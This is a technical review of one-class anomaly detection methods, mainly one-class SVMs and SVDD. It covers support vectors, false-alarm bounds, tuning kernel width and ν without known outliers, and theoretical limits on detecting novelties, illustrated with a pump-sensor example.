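The density estimate ranks the reading of 10 far below the others because it has no neighbours. The one-class SVM gives 10 the largest weight, which raises its score exactly to the threshold. If the plant recorded a hundred more readings between 0 and 3, the density score at 10 would drop below 0.01, but the hard boundary would still pass through 10.

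The better behaviour depends on what the isolated record is. If it is a fault, the density estimate correctly ranks it low. If it is a rare but legitimate cold start, the one-class SVM correctly includes it, whereas a density threshold would probably flag it. The normal data contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases.

### Rebuilding the boundary from single records

Hayashi and colleagues tested how much the optimisation contributes by removing it. A one-class SVM fitted to a single record needs no optimisation, because that record must have all the weight. The model's score for a new input is the input's similarity to that record, minus a constant. They fitted one such model per record and combined the scores by adding them up or by taking the highest, which comes from the most similar record. They point out that adding up the scores from all training records amounts to a density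 estimate.

They also tried keeping only the 200 or 1,000 most abnormal records, on the theory that these are the support vectors. To find them, they averaged the whole training set into one artificial record and kept the records least similar to it. On the protein data, keeping 200 records cut the fitting time from almost eight minutes to about a quarter of a second.

Each of the 27 test datasets has a small class and a large class. They treated each class in turn as normal and tested with both. These are the average probabilities, in per cent, that a normal input scores higher than an outlier:

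| Method | Small class as normal | Large class as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard one-class SVM | 76.2 | 61.4 |
| All records, scores added | 75.2 | 60.2 |
| 200 records, scores added | 73.4 | 63.5 |
| 200 records, highest score | 73.3 | 55.3 |
| 1,000 records, scores added | 75.2 | 61.1 |
| 1,000 records, highest score | 77.4 | 60.8 |

Hayashi and colleagues conclude that the ensemble achieves similar results and that finding the support vectors does not require optimisation. If equal weights do about as well as optimised ones, the choice of records might seem to matter less than support vector theory suggests.

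The results on individual datasets do not support this. In the first column, keeping 200 records gives the same score as keeping all of them on 19 of the 27 datasets, mostly because the small class has fewer than 200 training records. The second column is the real test of selection. There, adding up the scores of 200 records changes the result by more than ten points on 16 datasets, but the average hides this because eight are gains and eight are losses. The figure rises from 23.1 to 70.1 on a set of satellite images and falls from 85.3 to 63.2 on a mammography set. With all records in the sum, the result stays within ten points of the standard method on 25 of the 27 datasets.

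The boundary therefore depends heavily on which records remain, and the shortcut often keeps different records from those the optimisation would weight. Distance from the average is a poor guide to the edge when the data form several clusters. For a pump with two running speeds, the average lies between the two clusters, where there are no records, and the records farthest from it may all come from one speed. A similar problem could explain the failure on handwritten digits, where the figure stayed near 40 until the ensemble had about 250 records and then jumped at around 300.

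It is also not very surprising that the standard method and the full sum perform nearly equally. With ν at 0.5, at least half of the records are support vectors, so the optimised model is close to a density estimate. A test at ν = 0.01 would be more informative about boundaries that depend on few points. The measure also compares only how the methods rank inputs, whereas a monitor needs a threshold too, which the support vectors set in the standard method.

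The study contains stronger evidence that single records matter. Hayashi and colleagues treated the small class as normal and scored up to 1,000 single-record models separately. Averaged over the datasets, the best record scored 80.5, higher than the standard one-class SVM, and the worst scored 38.5. But they could identify the best record only by looking at the test data, including the outliers.

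### Variants that resist stray records

Several variants are designed to reduce the influence of stray points. According to *One Class Classification for Anomaly Detection* (2011), the SVDD slack variables have no clear geometric meaning. In the example with ν = 0.5, the readings 10 and 0 lie 2.6 units and 1 unit outside the boundary, but their slacks are 23.4 and 7.4, because SVDD measures slack as the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius. The paper proposes two other definitions of slack, one of which proved more robust to outliers and gave tighter boundaries.

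Hayashi and colleagues report that other researchers treat part of the training set as outliers, assuming that it contains some contamination. The unlabelled records chosen this way serve as something like known outliers, although their labels come from an assumption rather than an observed fault. If the assumption is wrong, the method shifts the boundary to exclude healthy records, most likely those at a sparse edge of the data.

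### Counting support vectors to bound false alarms

The dependence on a few records also has a benefit. It lets an engineer estimate the false alarm rate without setting any records aside.

A leave-one-out test on n + 1 records, drawn independently from the same source, fits the boundary to n of them and checks whether it rejects the record left out. The test repeats this for every record. A record strictly inside the boundary fitted to all n + 1 records has zero weight, so leaving it out does not move the boundary, and the boundary still accepts it. Only records on or outside that boundary, which are normally the support vectors, can be rejected when left out. The share of rejected records is therefore at most the number of support vectors divided by n + 1.

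Each left-out record can stand in for a new normal input because all the records come from the same source and their order is arbitrary. On average over possible training sets, the false alarm rate of a boundary fitted to n records is therefore at most the expected number of support vectors in a fit to n + 1 records, divided by n + 1. *Machine Learning* (2025) gives essentially the same bound on the probability of error for ordinary two-class support vector machines, and says that support vectors usually make up 3 to 5 per cent of the training points.

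In the hard form, the support vectors among the five readings are 0 and 10. Both fail the check and the other three readings pass, so the share that fails is two in five. For a single sensor with continuous readings, the lowest and highest readings always determine the hard region. The expected false alarm rate with n independent readings is then exactly 2/(n + 1), which is 0.004 per cent for fifty thousand readings.

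The bound is less useful when ν is large, because the share of support vectors is never below ν. It also does not cover the miss rate. A very loose boundary often has few support vectors and therefore a low bound, so an engineer who chose the kernel width only by the number of support vectors would tend to make the boundary too loose.

A plant has one training set and one boundary, so an average over possible training sets is not quite what it needs. Campi and Garatti (2020), in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, showed how to compute lower and upper limits on the false alarm rate of the fitted boundary. They count the training records on or outside the SVDD sphere, then calculate the limits from this count, the total number of training records and a chosen confidence level. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the data are distributed.

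In their numerical case, 105 of 2,000 records, or 5.25 per cent, lie on or outside the boundary. With 99.99 per cent confidence, the true rate lies between 3.2 and 8 per cent. The case uses a regression method, but the same formula gives the same limits for SVDD. As a check, they repeated the regression on 200 fresh samples of 2,000 records and tested each solution on 10,000 further points. All 200 error rates fell within their intervals.

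Raising the confidence level in this formula widens the interval only slightly, so it is practical to compare several settings. If an engineer tries fifteen values of C at this confidence level, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most 0.15 per cent.

The number of training points outside the boundary is not enough to estimate how often new points will fall outside it, because the boundary was fitted to those points. Garatti and Campi (2026) give an extreme example in *Learning by Compression*, where points chosen at random on a circle are joined into a polygon. No training point lies outside the polygon, so the training error is zero, but a new point on the circle falls outside it with probability 1. The fraction of training points that are corners gives the correct estimate, because every training point is a corner.

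The same paper proves that the upper limit can be the plain ratio plus a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however many records are in the count. This is the fastest possible rate for estimating the probability of a fixed event, so fitting the boundary to the data does not slow the estimate down. Earlier results had an extra logarithmic factor. *A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization* (Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek, 2024) traces the parallels between these guarantees and older ones from learning theory.

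Garatti and Campi acknowledge that the 2026 formula is weaker at realistic sizes. For 2,000 records and a count of 105, it gives an upper limit of about 23 per cent, compared with 8 per cent from the 2020 formula. If 500 of the pump's 50,000 records lie on or outside the boundary, then at 99 per cent confidence the 2020 formula puts the false alarm rate between about 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, and the 2026 formula gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent.

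All these results assume independent records. The pump's sensor produced a record about every ten minutes, and neighbouring records resemble each other, so its fifty thousand records contain less information than the same number of independent ones. The limits also do not cover a change in the plant after training, such as a hotter summer or a new kind of impeller.

### When the solution is not unique

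Wang, Chung and Wang (2011) showed in *Theoretical analysis for solution of support vector data description* that the centre of the SVDD sphere is always unique. The radius can be non-unique only if C is 1 divided by a whole number, which means that νn is a whole number. Campi and Garatti draw on these results.

This explains why the radius was ambiguous for the five readings at ν = 0.4, where νn is 2. Round settings easily make νn a whole number, such as 500 for fifty thousand records and ν = 0.01. Even then, the radius is ambiguous only if no record has an intermediate weight. Campi and Garatti take the smallest radius rather than the midpoint that Chang and colleagues use. For the five readings, the smallest radius gives an accepted region from 1 to 9.

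Different sets of weights can define the same sphere. For example, with a linear kernel and four records at the corners of a square, the smallest enclosing circle passes through all four. Putting half the weight on each end of either diagonal gives the same centre as putting a quarter on every corner. Deleting any one corner leaves the circle unchanged. Campi and Garatti avoid this problem by counting records by position instead of weight, and by assuming that the data never concentrate on the surface of a sphere. Sensor readings rounded to whole numbers violate that assumption.

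With a Gaussian kernel and no duplicate records, the weights are unique. When a record is duplicated, the optimisation determines the total weight of its copies but not how that weight is split among them. If the pump's highest reading occurs twice, an engineer can delete either copy without moving the hard boundary, but deleting both will move it.

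## Can the boundary be fitted and tuned without known outliers?

Fitting the boundary requires no known outliers. The standard optimisation problems contain only the normal records, their weights, a kernel and the setting C or ν. The one-class SVM also uses the origin of the feature space as a stand-in for a second class, which requires no extra data.

Later papers that use these methods also describe training without outliers. *One-Class Classification for Intrusion Detection on Vehicular Networks* (2023) describes SVDD as training only on data from the target class. In *Trimming the Risk*, a study of factory inspection systems, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) write that one-class SVMs and similar methods "do not require OOD [out-of-distribution] training samples".

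Christensen and colleagues do not claim that one-class SVMs need known outliers. They describe the one-class SVM and SVDD simply as estimators that enclose a sampled distribution, and the first version of their paper, from January 2026, does not mention one-class SVMs at all. Their own method takes out-of-distribution samples as a second input and shrinks its kernels until every such sample lies outside the boundary, but they ran it without known outliers in one of their tests.

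The algorithms can produce a boundary from normal data alone, so the claim is false if it means that they cannot. The plant can fit a boundary to its pump records today, but it still has to choose ν and the kernel width, and normal data help much less with those choices.

### What normal data leave open

Normal data are enough to control the false alarm rate. Suppose the plant holds back 12,500 of its 50,000 records and wants at most 1 per cent false alarms. It can score the held-out records and set the threshold at the 125th lowest score. If new normal inputs come from the same source, the chance that one scores below the threshold is at most 125 in 12,501. Christensen and colleagues set their threshold with this procedure, known as split-conformal calibration.

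With an ordinary classifier, an engineer can choose settings by cross-validation, fitting to part of the labelled data and counting both kinds of error on the rest. Theissler and Dear point out that this is impossible with one class, because the boundary can only accept or reject normal records. The held-out records contain no information about missed outliers, so a boundary that accepts every possible input would score perfectly on them.

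A target false alarm rate does not determine the kernel width and ν either. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, consider a user who will tolerate a rate of 5 per cent. The share of support vectors estimates the false alarm rate, so the user can adjust the two settings until 5 per cent of the training records are support vectors. But many pairs of values satisfy this single condition.

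The resulting boundaries can be very different. Suppose a sensor's normal readings are spread evenly over two bands, from 0 to 1 at the pump's slow speed and from 9 to 10 at its fast speed. An engineer fits one boundary with a kernel width of s = 20 and another with s = 1, then sets each threshold to reject 1 per cent of held-out normal readings. The wide kernel gives a single interval from about 0.01 to 9.99. The narrow one gives two intervals, each about 0.99 long. The false alarm rates are the same, but the first region is five times as long as the second. The miss rates depend on where the faults are:

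| Location of the faults | Miss rate, s = 20 | Miss rate, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 99.8% | 19.8% |
| Between 2 and 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Above 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Spread evenly over the two normal bands | 99% | 99% |

The choice of width can therefore have a large effect or none, even though the normal readings are identical in every row. Large differences also occur in real data. Tax found a tenfold gap in error between two kernels on one imox class, but needed outliers from the other classes to measure it.

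### Defaults and rules of thumb

The simplest option is to use the software's default settings, but these vary between packages. Alibaba Cloud's product documentation page *one class svm outlier detection* gives a default ν of 0.01, whereas scikit-learn's default is 0.5. For 50,000 pump records, the first value allows at most 500 outside the boundary and the second at most 25,000.

By default, Alibaba Cloud sets the kernel width s to the square root of the number of features, which is about 4.5 for records of twenty numbers. This is reasonable if the engineer has scaled every feature to unit variance, because the average squared distance between two records is then 40, which gives a similarity of exp(−40/20), or 0.14. Without scaling, the similarities depend on the units. If the plant switches from millimetres to micrometres, every distance grows a thousandfold and almost all the similarities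 fall to zero.

Distance-based rules avoid this problem because the width scales with the units. A common one sets s to the median distance between training records. It works well for a single compact cluster but can be unstable for the pump with two speeds. If the pump spends equal time at each speed, slightly more than half of all pairs of records come from different bands, so the median is about 8 and the boundary accepts a reading of 5. If the pump spends 60 per cent of its time at one speed, 52 per cent of pairs come from the same band. The median then drops to about 0.8, and the boundary rejects 5. Whether the monitor catches the fault can therefore depend on a small change in the production schedule.

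Another approach chooses the kernel width by counting support vectors. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) uses a one-class SVM to mark where a model's predictions are trustworthy, and describes a common procedure that starts with a narrow kernel and widens it until the number of support vectors stops falling much. For the readings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 with ν = 0.5, there are five support vectors at s = 0.5 and three at both s = 2 and s = 20. The procedure would stop at s = 2, the most sensible of the three values. It reaches s = 2 before s = 20, which has the same count, only because it starts with a narrow kernel.

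The consistency rule works in the opposite direction, starting with a wide kernel and narrowing it for as long as the false alarm rate on held-out records stays consistent with ν. With ν = 0.01 and 12,500 held-out records, the engineer expects about 125 rejections and might allow up to 147, which is two standard errors higher. When the kernel is so narrow that the boundary fits tightly around individual records, rejections exceed this limit, and the engineer returns to the last width that passed.

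This gives the tightest boundary the data can support, which for the two-speed pump would exclude the gap between the bands. It is a sensible choice for a monitor whose misses are worse than its false alarms, but it assumes that tighter is better. The result also depends on how the engineer splits the data. Because neighbouring pump records resemble each other, a random split leaves a near-copy of almost every held-out record in the training set, and widths that are far too narrow will pass. Holding out whole weeks would be safer.

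### Artificial outliers in a sphere

Tax and Duin wanted a procedure that would choose both settings at once and penalise loose boundaries directly. Assuming outliers are spread uniformly, an engineer can estimate the miss rate by scattering artificial points around the normal data and finding the fraction that fall inside the boundary.

They scatter the points in the smallest sphere that encloses all the training records. Producing uniform points in a sphere with d dimensions takes a few steps:

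1. Draw d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. Together they give a point in a random direction from the origin.
2. Compute the point's squared length, which follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.
3. Apply that distribution's cumulative function to the squared length, which gives a number u spread evenly between 0 and 1.
4. Rescale the point to have length u^(1/d). The exponent is needed because the share of a unit sphere's volume within distance r of the centre is r^d. (The paper prints the exponent as 2/d, which would crowd the points towards the centre.)
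5. Multiply by the radius of the enclosing sphere and move the result to its centre.

For each candidate pair of s and ν, the procedure then fits SVDD to the normal records alone and computes

Λ = λ × (share of training records that are support vectors) + (1 − λ) × (share of artificial outliers accepted).

The first share estimates the false alarm rate, and the second estimates the miss rate. The pair with the lowest Λ is chosen. The artificial points affect only this comparison, so each candidate boundary is still fitted only to normal data.

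For the five readings, the enclosing sphere is the interval from 0 to 10. With ν fixed at 0.5, the three widths score as follows:

| Kernel width s | Support vectors | Interval accepted | Λ at λ = 0.5 | Λ at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 62% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.31 |

At λ = 0.5, the procedure picks s = 2. At λ = 0.3, it picks s = 0.5 and produces a monitor that rejects nearly everything. Instead of choosing a kernel width, the user has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, which a plant manager can do.

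Tax and Duin used λ = 0.5 in their experiments. On a banana-shaped cloud of points with one stray point, they drew 1,000 artificial outliers and obtained a boundary that followed the banana shape and left some of the normal points outside. They also fitted SVDD to images of handwritten threes, after compressing each image from 1,024 pixels to about 30 numbers. For these images, they needed 100,000 artificial outliers to get a reasonably reliable estimate of the accepted volume.

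The number rises so steeply because the difference between the volumes of two regions grows as dimensions are added. Tax and Duin give the example of normal data that fill a cube of side 1, with outliers drawn from a cube of side 1.1. In 10 dimensions, the larger cube has 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the volume of the smaller. They mistakenly put the ratio in 20 dimensions at more than 3,000. The correct ratio is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and it reaches 3,000 only at about 84 dimensions.

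Their general point holds, and it explains why they preferred to draw artificial outliers from a sphere rather than a box. A circle fills 79 per cent of the square around it. In 10 dimensions, a sphere fills 0.25 per cent of its box, and in 20 dimensions only one point in 40 million from the box would land inside the sphere. If the normal data are roughly round, almost every artificial outlier drawn from a box in high dimensions lands in the corners and is wasted.

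Using a sphere only delays the problem. Suppose the boundary accepts a ball with 80 per cent of the enclosing sphere's radius, which is not a tight fit. Its share of the volume is 0.8^d:

| Dimensions | Share of the sphere accepted | Expected hits from 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64,000 |
| 10 | 11% | 10,700 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 1,150 |
| 30 | 0.12% | 124 |
| 64 | 0.00006% | 0.06 |

With 124 hits, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 per cent, which is still usable. The records from Tax's submersible pump have 64 dimensions, and with that many there would usually be no hits. Khan and Madden put the practical limit of the sphere method at about 30 dimensions.

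Beyond that limit, the method tends to err dangerously, by missing outliers. When no artificial points land inside any candidate boundary, the second term of Λ is zero for all of them, so the boundary with the fewest support vectors, which is often a loose one, has the lowest Λ. In 64 dimensions, the boundary could expand to 80 per cent of the sphere's radius without measurably increasing Λ, so a plant that used the method on raw sensor records would probably get a monitor that misses too much.

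Compressing the records first, as Tax and Duin did with the digits, makes the count feasible again, but it hides any fault that shows up only in the discarded part of the signal. Even when the volume is exact, it equals the miss rate only if faults are spread evenly through the sphere.

### Outliers made from normal records

If random points rarely land near the boundary, it makes sense to put the artificial outliers there deliberately. One method finds the training records at the edge of the data using the directions of each record's nearest neighbours. An interior record has neighbours on all sides, while an edge record has nearly all of them on one side. The method moves each edge record a short step away from its neighbours to make a pseudo-outlier. It also moves records a short step towards their neighbours to make pseudo-normal inputs, then picks the settings that give the fewest errors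 on the two sets.

Among the five readings, 0, 3 and 10 are edge records. Moving one unit outward from them gives pseudo-outliers at −1, 4 and 11, and moving halfway between neighbours gives pseudo-normal inputs at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. With ν = 0.5, the boundary at s = 20 wrongly accepts 4 and wrongly rejects 0.5. At s = 0.5, it rejects all three pseudo-normal inputs. At s = 2, it makes no errors.

The method needs only a few pseudo-outliers per edge record, so it avoids the waste of filling a high-dimensional sphere with them, although finding the edge becomes harder as dimensions increase. Its main weakness is that the step length determines what counts as a fault. Placing a pseudo-outlier one unit from the data means treating a reading one unit outside the normal range as a fault. The method also treats the isolated reading at 10 as a legitimate edge, even if it came from an unnoticed fault.

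On images, an engineer can make more realistic pseudo-outliers by damaging normal examples in ways that might happen in use. Abbassi and colleagues did this for two inspection systems, one for printing on popsicle sticks and one for glass bottles. They fitted an isolation forest, a one-class method that isolates unusual inputs with random splits, to normal images. They then blurred, brightened and sharpened those images to moderate and harmful degrees, and chose the forest settings that accepted most of the moderate changes and rejected most of the harmful ones. For brightness, where 1 is the original image, they counted factors of 1.5 and 1.8 as moderate and 2.5 and 3 as harmful.

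The systems were then tested on real changes in the factory. On the popsicle sticks, the inspection model's F1 score, a combined measure of false and missed detections, fell from 93.2 per cent in validation to 45.7 per cent on a difficult batch from production. Across both systems, less than 9 per cent of the wrongly labelled production images remained after this filter and an earlier one based on the model's confidence. This suggests that tuning on artificial damage can carry over to real conditions, although the confidence filter accounts for part of the reduction. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that the altered images may not represent every possible change. Their experts also had to decide which degrees of damage were harmful, so human judgement still determined the tightness of the boundary, between factors of 1.8 and 2.5.

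Christensen and colleagues tried another stand-in for outliers by scattering points in and around the region of the normal data and treating those outside the normal data's convex hull as outliers. For the aircraft collision-avoidance data, the precision and recall curves measured against the hull almost matched those measured against the true region, with R² values above 0.99. They concluded that the hull could guide the choice of threshold when the true region is unknown.

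This test was easy because the true region was a box. A box is convex, so the hull of 622,110 points inside it was bound to be close to it. For the two-speed pump, the hull runs from 0 to 10, so a reading of 5 would count as normal. Christensen and colleagues warn that real operating conditions often have gaps that a hull would fill.

### Known outliers behind benchmark scores

In published work, researchers often tune more directly, by trying several settings and choosing the one that works best on real outliers. *Exploring Optimal Transport for Event-Level Anomaly Detection at the Large Hadron Collider* (2024) describes one-class SVMs as "fully unsupervised". The study trains its one-class SVM on 2,000 simulated background events (collisions that known physics explains), with ν fixed at 0.2. It chooses the kernel width by testing six values on held-out background events together with events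 from all four of its new-physics signals.

The study uses separate signal events to choose the kernel width, so it does not tune on its test set. But those events include all four kinds of signal, and a physicist looking for an unknown particle would have no examples of it. A fairer test would choose the width with three of the signals and measure performance on the fourth. The paper discloses its procedure, but a reader who sees only a score labelled "unsupervised" would not know that the tuning used known outliers.

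Tuning on the test set would also inflate the score, because the best of many settings on one test set is partly lucky and will usually do worse on the next. The gap between that score and one from default settings is therefore a poor estimate of how much a plant would lose by having no known outliers for tuning.

Information about outliers can also enter through the features, since some of the best-scoring methods on the one-class image benchmark use pretrained networks. Hayashi and colleagues explain in their 2024 review that such a network can already represent classes other than the normal one, so its features may separate them from the normal class before anyone fits a boundary. They would allow pretraining only on wholly artificial data. A monitor for an unusual industrial sensor may have no comparable network, and the benchmark score would then overstate how well it can detect novelties.

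Artificial outliers also make it harder to say whether a method uses outliers in training. *Quality assurance of organs-at-risk delineation in radiotherapy* (2024) uses a one-class SVM to find badly drawn outlines of organs in treatment plans. It describes one-class methods as working without training examples from other classes, and it trains on high-quality outlines. But during training it also adds Gaussian noise to the network's features to create abnormal samples. The method therefore needs no known bad outlines, but it does not rely on normal data alone, because someone chose what the noise should look like.

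The proportion of outliers in the test data can distort a score even when the tuning is sound. Khan and Madden warn that accuracy is misleading if that proportion is too small. With 95 normal records and 5 faults, a monitor that accepts everything is 95 per cent accurate. An engineer comparing published methods therefore needs separate false alarm and miss rates. The engineer also needs to know the source of any outliers the researchers used to choose the features, settings or threshold.

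## What does theory say can be learned from normal data alone?

Tuning on normal data can set the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. More normal data would not help, because the miss rate depends on where the outliers lie.

### Same false alarms, different misses

Let P be the distribution of normal inputs and Q the distribution of outliers, with densities p and q. The false alarm rate is the probability that a normal input falls outside the accepted region, and the miss rate is the probability that an outlier falls inside it.

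Suppose a vibration sensor on the pump returns readings from 0.1 to 10. In normal running, 5 per cent of readings lie in a low band from 0.1 to 1, 90 per cent in a middle band from 1 to 6, and 5 per cent in a high band from 6 to 10, spread evenly within each band. A plant that tolerates 5 per cent false alarms could flag either the low band or the high band. The miss rates would be:

| Location of the faults | Flag the high band | Flag the low band |
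|---|---|---|
| 80% high, 10% middle, 10% low | 20% | 90% |
| 80% low, 10% middle, 10% high | 90% | 20% |
| Spread evenly from 0.1 to 10 | 60% | 91% |
| Spread evenly on a decibel scale | 89% | 50% |

Even if the plant knew P exactly, it would have no basis for choosing between the two columns. If it also knew Q, it could use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the best region, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio q/p until it used up its allowance of false alarms. In the first row, this ratio is 2 in the low band, 0.11 in the middle and 16 in the high band, so the plant would flag the high band.

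### Density level sets and the reference distribution

Without Q, a common approach is to flag the inputs where normal data are least dense. The accepted region is then a density level set, the set of inputs where the density of normal data exceeds a chosen level. That density per unit is 0.056 in the low band, 0.18 in the middle band and 0.0125 in the high band, so a level of 0.03 flags only the high band.

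This choice involves an assumption about outliers. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) point out in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that a density level set is optimal if the outlier density q is constant wherever normal inputs occur, and that most work on novelty detection implicitly assumes this. If the outlier distribution Q is far from uniform and overlaps substantially with the normal distribution P, the resulting detectors can perform arbitrarily poorly.

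Which distribution counts as uniform also depends on the scale of measurement. Engineers often record vibration in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which the low band becomes the widest of the three and the high band the narrowest. The normal data are then least dense in the low band, so the same rule, applied to the same pump records, flags low readings instead of high ones.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made this choice explicit. They measure the density of normal data relative to a reference distribution with density r, which gives the ratio h = p/r. Suppose someone mixes normal inputs and reference points in the proportion 1 to t. The probability that a point from the mixture is a normal input is

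p/(p + t r) = h/(h + t),

which is above one half exactly when h is above t. The best classifier for telling normal inputs from reference points therefore accepts exactly the level set where h > t. With a reference distribution that is uniform over the raw readings, h is 0.55, 1.78 and 0.12 in the low, middle and high bands. With one that is uniform in decibels, it is 0.10, 2.31 and 0.45. At t = 0.3, the first classifier flags the high band and the second flags the low band.

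The classifier's error is

(false alarm rate + t × share of the reference distribution accepted) / (1 + t).

This has the same form as the criterion that Tax and Duin used to choose settings with artificial outliers, with their λ equal to 1/(1 + t). An engineer can estimate the error from held-out normal records and reference points, but can't directly measure how far a fitted region is from the true level set, because that set is unknown. Steinwart and colleagues proved that a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible error if and only if the accepted regions approach the level set.

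They also trained a support vector machine on normal data and reference points and compared it with the one-class SVM. One test used 11,664 hourly records of a computer's outgoing network traffic, with 12 features each and a uniform reference distribution. Their method had a much lower error than the one-class SVM at nearly all levels of t. They acknowledge that the comparison may penalise the one-class SVM, because the error counts accepted reference points and the one-class SVM is fitted without them.

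A low error in this sense does not guarantee that the monitor detects real faults. The reference distribution and t cannot be wrong if an anomaly is defined as a reading where h is below t, because they are part of that definition. But when the goal is to detect worn bearings, they are guesses about worn bearings. Steinwart and colleagues warn that a detector can then come close to the best possible error against the reference distribution and still do badly on the actual faults.

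### When the one-class SVM finds the level set

The limiting behaviour of the one-class SVM implies a reference distribution, although the method does not take one as input. *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms* (Vert and Vert, 2006) shows that, with a Gaussian kernel, the fitted function approaches a truncated version of the density of the normal data as the number of records grows. This holds when the regularisation setting, which corresponds to ν, stays fixed and the kernel width shrinks towards zero slowly enough. The limit is proportional to the density up to a certain height and flat above it.

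Any threshold strictly below this plateau gives a region whose excess mass approaches that of the true level set. Excess mass is the share of normal data in the region minus the chosen density level times the region's volume. The proof assumes that the records are independent, that the density is bounded and is zero outside some bounded region, and that the truncated density is not too irregular.

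Because the measure uses ordinary volume, the implied reference distribution is uniform in whatever units the records use. With a suitable threshold, the method would flag the high band if trained on raw readings and the low band if trained on decibels. The theorem would hold in both cases, but for any particular kind of fault, at least one of the two monitors would be a poor choice.

The result also does not cover a fixed kernel width, which is what a plant with one training set has. It does not cover the standard one-class SVM boundary either, which lies at the height of the plateau. The limiting function is flat there, so small errors in the fit can move the boundary a long way.

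Convergence can be very slow as well. Under one of the smoothness conditions, the upper bound on the squared distance between the fitted function and its target shrinks roughly as n^(−2/7) with one measurement per record and n^(−1/32) with twenty, where n is the number of records. Halving the bound takes about 11 times as many records with one measurement and about 4 billion times as many with twenty. Actual errors may fall faster, but the theorem guarantees little for fifty thousand pump records with twenty measurements each.

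### Detection with no assumption about outliers

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no detector of single inputs can recognize every possible departure from P as novel. Their result covers any method that computes a score from one input and compares it with a threshold, even if the method uses exact knowledge of P. The only condition is that different inputs can share a score. For every such score, there is a Q different from P on which the detector does no better than random guessing.

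The proof rearranges probability among inputs with the same score. Suppose the pump has two sensors whose normal readings vary independently around zero, each following the same bell curve. The density of normal pairs then depends only on their distance from the origin. Suppose also that a fault moves every pair onto the diagonal line, where the two readings are equal, without changing its distance from the origin. The scores from the faulty pump have the same distribution as before, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag only 1 per cent of the faulty pairs.

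The proposition applies only to decisions about one input at a time, and an engineer who plotted a week of these readings would notice the line at once. It also does not show that a given monitor misses the faults that matter to a plant's operators, because the undetectable Q depends on the score. A different score could detect the diagonal fault but would miss others.

Zhang and colleagues note that if outliers never fall where normal inputs can occur, a perfect model of the normal density separates the two completely, because the density is zero at every outlier. Only the edge of the normal region then matters, and they describe the one-class SVM and SVDD as methods that estimate this region. The choice of units also matters less, because changing to decibels can reorder densities within the normal range but cannot move an outside reading into it.

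The difficulty then lies in estimation, and normal data may not reveal the errors. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a million equally likely normal inputs and 10,000 outliers. Suppose a model wrongly assigns 1 per cent of the total probability to the outliers. Each outlier has a probability of one in a million, slightly higher than that of any normal input, so the model ranks every outlier as more normal than the normal data. Yet its average log-likelihood on normal inputs, a standard measure of fit, falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255.

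They suspect that errors of this kind explain why a model trained on pictures of clothing can assign higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, a well-known failure of image models. Their explanation assumes that the two kinds of image do not overlap, which they admit nobody can test.

### When detection is learnable

Learning theory studies whether an algorithm's results approach the best possible as its training set grows. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies this question to detectors trained without outliers. It starts with a set of permitted pairs of P and Q and a set of rules the algorithm can choose from. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule for every permitted pair, at a rate that does not depend on the pair.

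If every pair is permitted, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial set of rules. Even one overlapping pair makes it unlearnable if the share of outliers in operation can take any value and the available rules can achieve zero false alarms and zero misses, though not necessarily with the same rule.

The first row of the pump table shows why. Flagging the high band gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a miss rate of 20 per cent. If 1 per cent of operating readings are faulty, this rule misclassifies 5.2 per cent of all readings, while accepting everything misclassifies only 1 per cent. If 10 per cent are faulty, flagging the high band is better, with 6.5 per cent misclassified against 10 per cent. Normal training data contain no information about the share of faults. A plant that fixes its false alarm rate in advance avoids this problem, but still needs to know where the faults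 lie.

Ruling out overlap does not always help. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for pairs that never overlap, under three conditions:

- The set of rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility.
- For every input, at least one rule flags it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.

The first condition excludes Gaussian-kernel boundaries with an unlimited number of support vectors, because their VC dimension is infinite. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved impossibility for non-overlapping pairs without restricting the rules. If a share π of operating inputs are outliers, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) for all such pairs. When π is 10 per cent, this bound is 9 per cent, only slightly better than the 10 per cent error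 from accepting every input. This is because infinitely many pairs are consistent with any finite set of normal records, and outliers could lie in any of the gaps between those records. An algorithm that rejects all these possible outliers must also reject a lot of normal data.

These results concern guarantees over a whole set of pairs, so they do not show that a monitor will fail at a particular plant. Both papers also identify assumptions that make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues show that in the one-class case, with finitely many possible inputs and no overlap, detection is learnable only if the set of rules contains practically every possible rule. They take this as a reason to use high-capacity models. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the theory to common evaluation measures and again found both impossibility theorems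 and practical cases in which the theorems' conditions may not hold.

The simplest positive result applies when every outlier is known to lie more than a distance τ from every possible normal input. A monitor can then accept any input within τ of a training record. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this monitor never accepts an outlier and that its false alarm rate falls towards zero as the training records fill the normal region. If the size of the normal region also has a known limit, they can state in advance how many records are enough.

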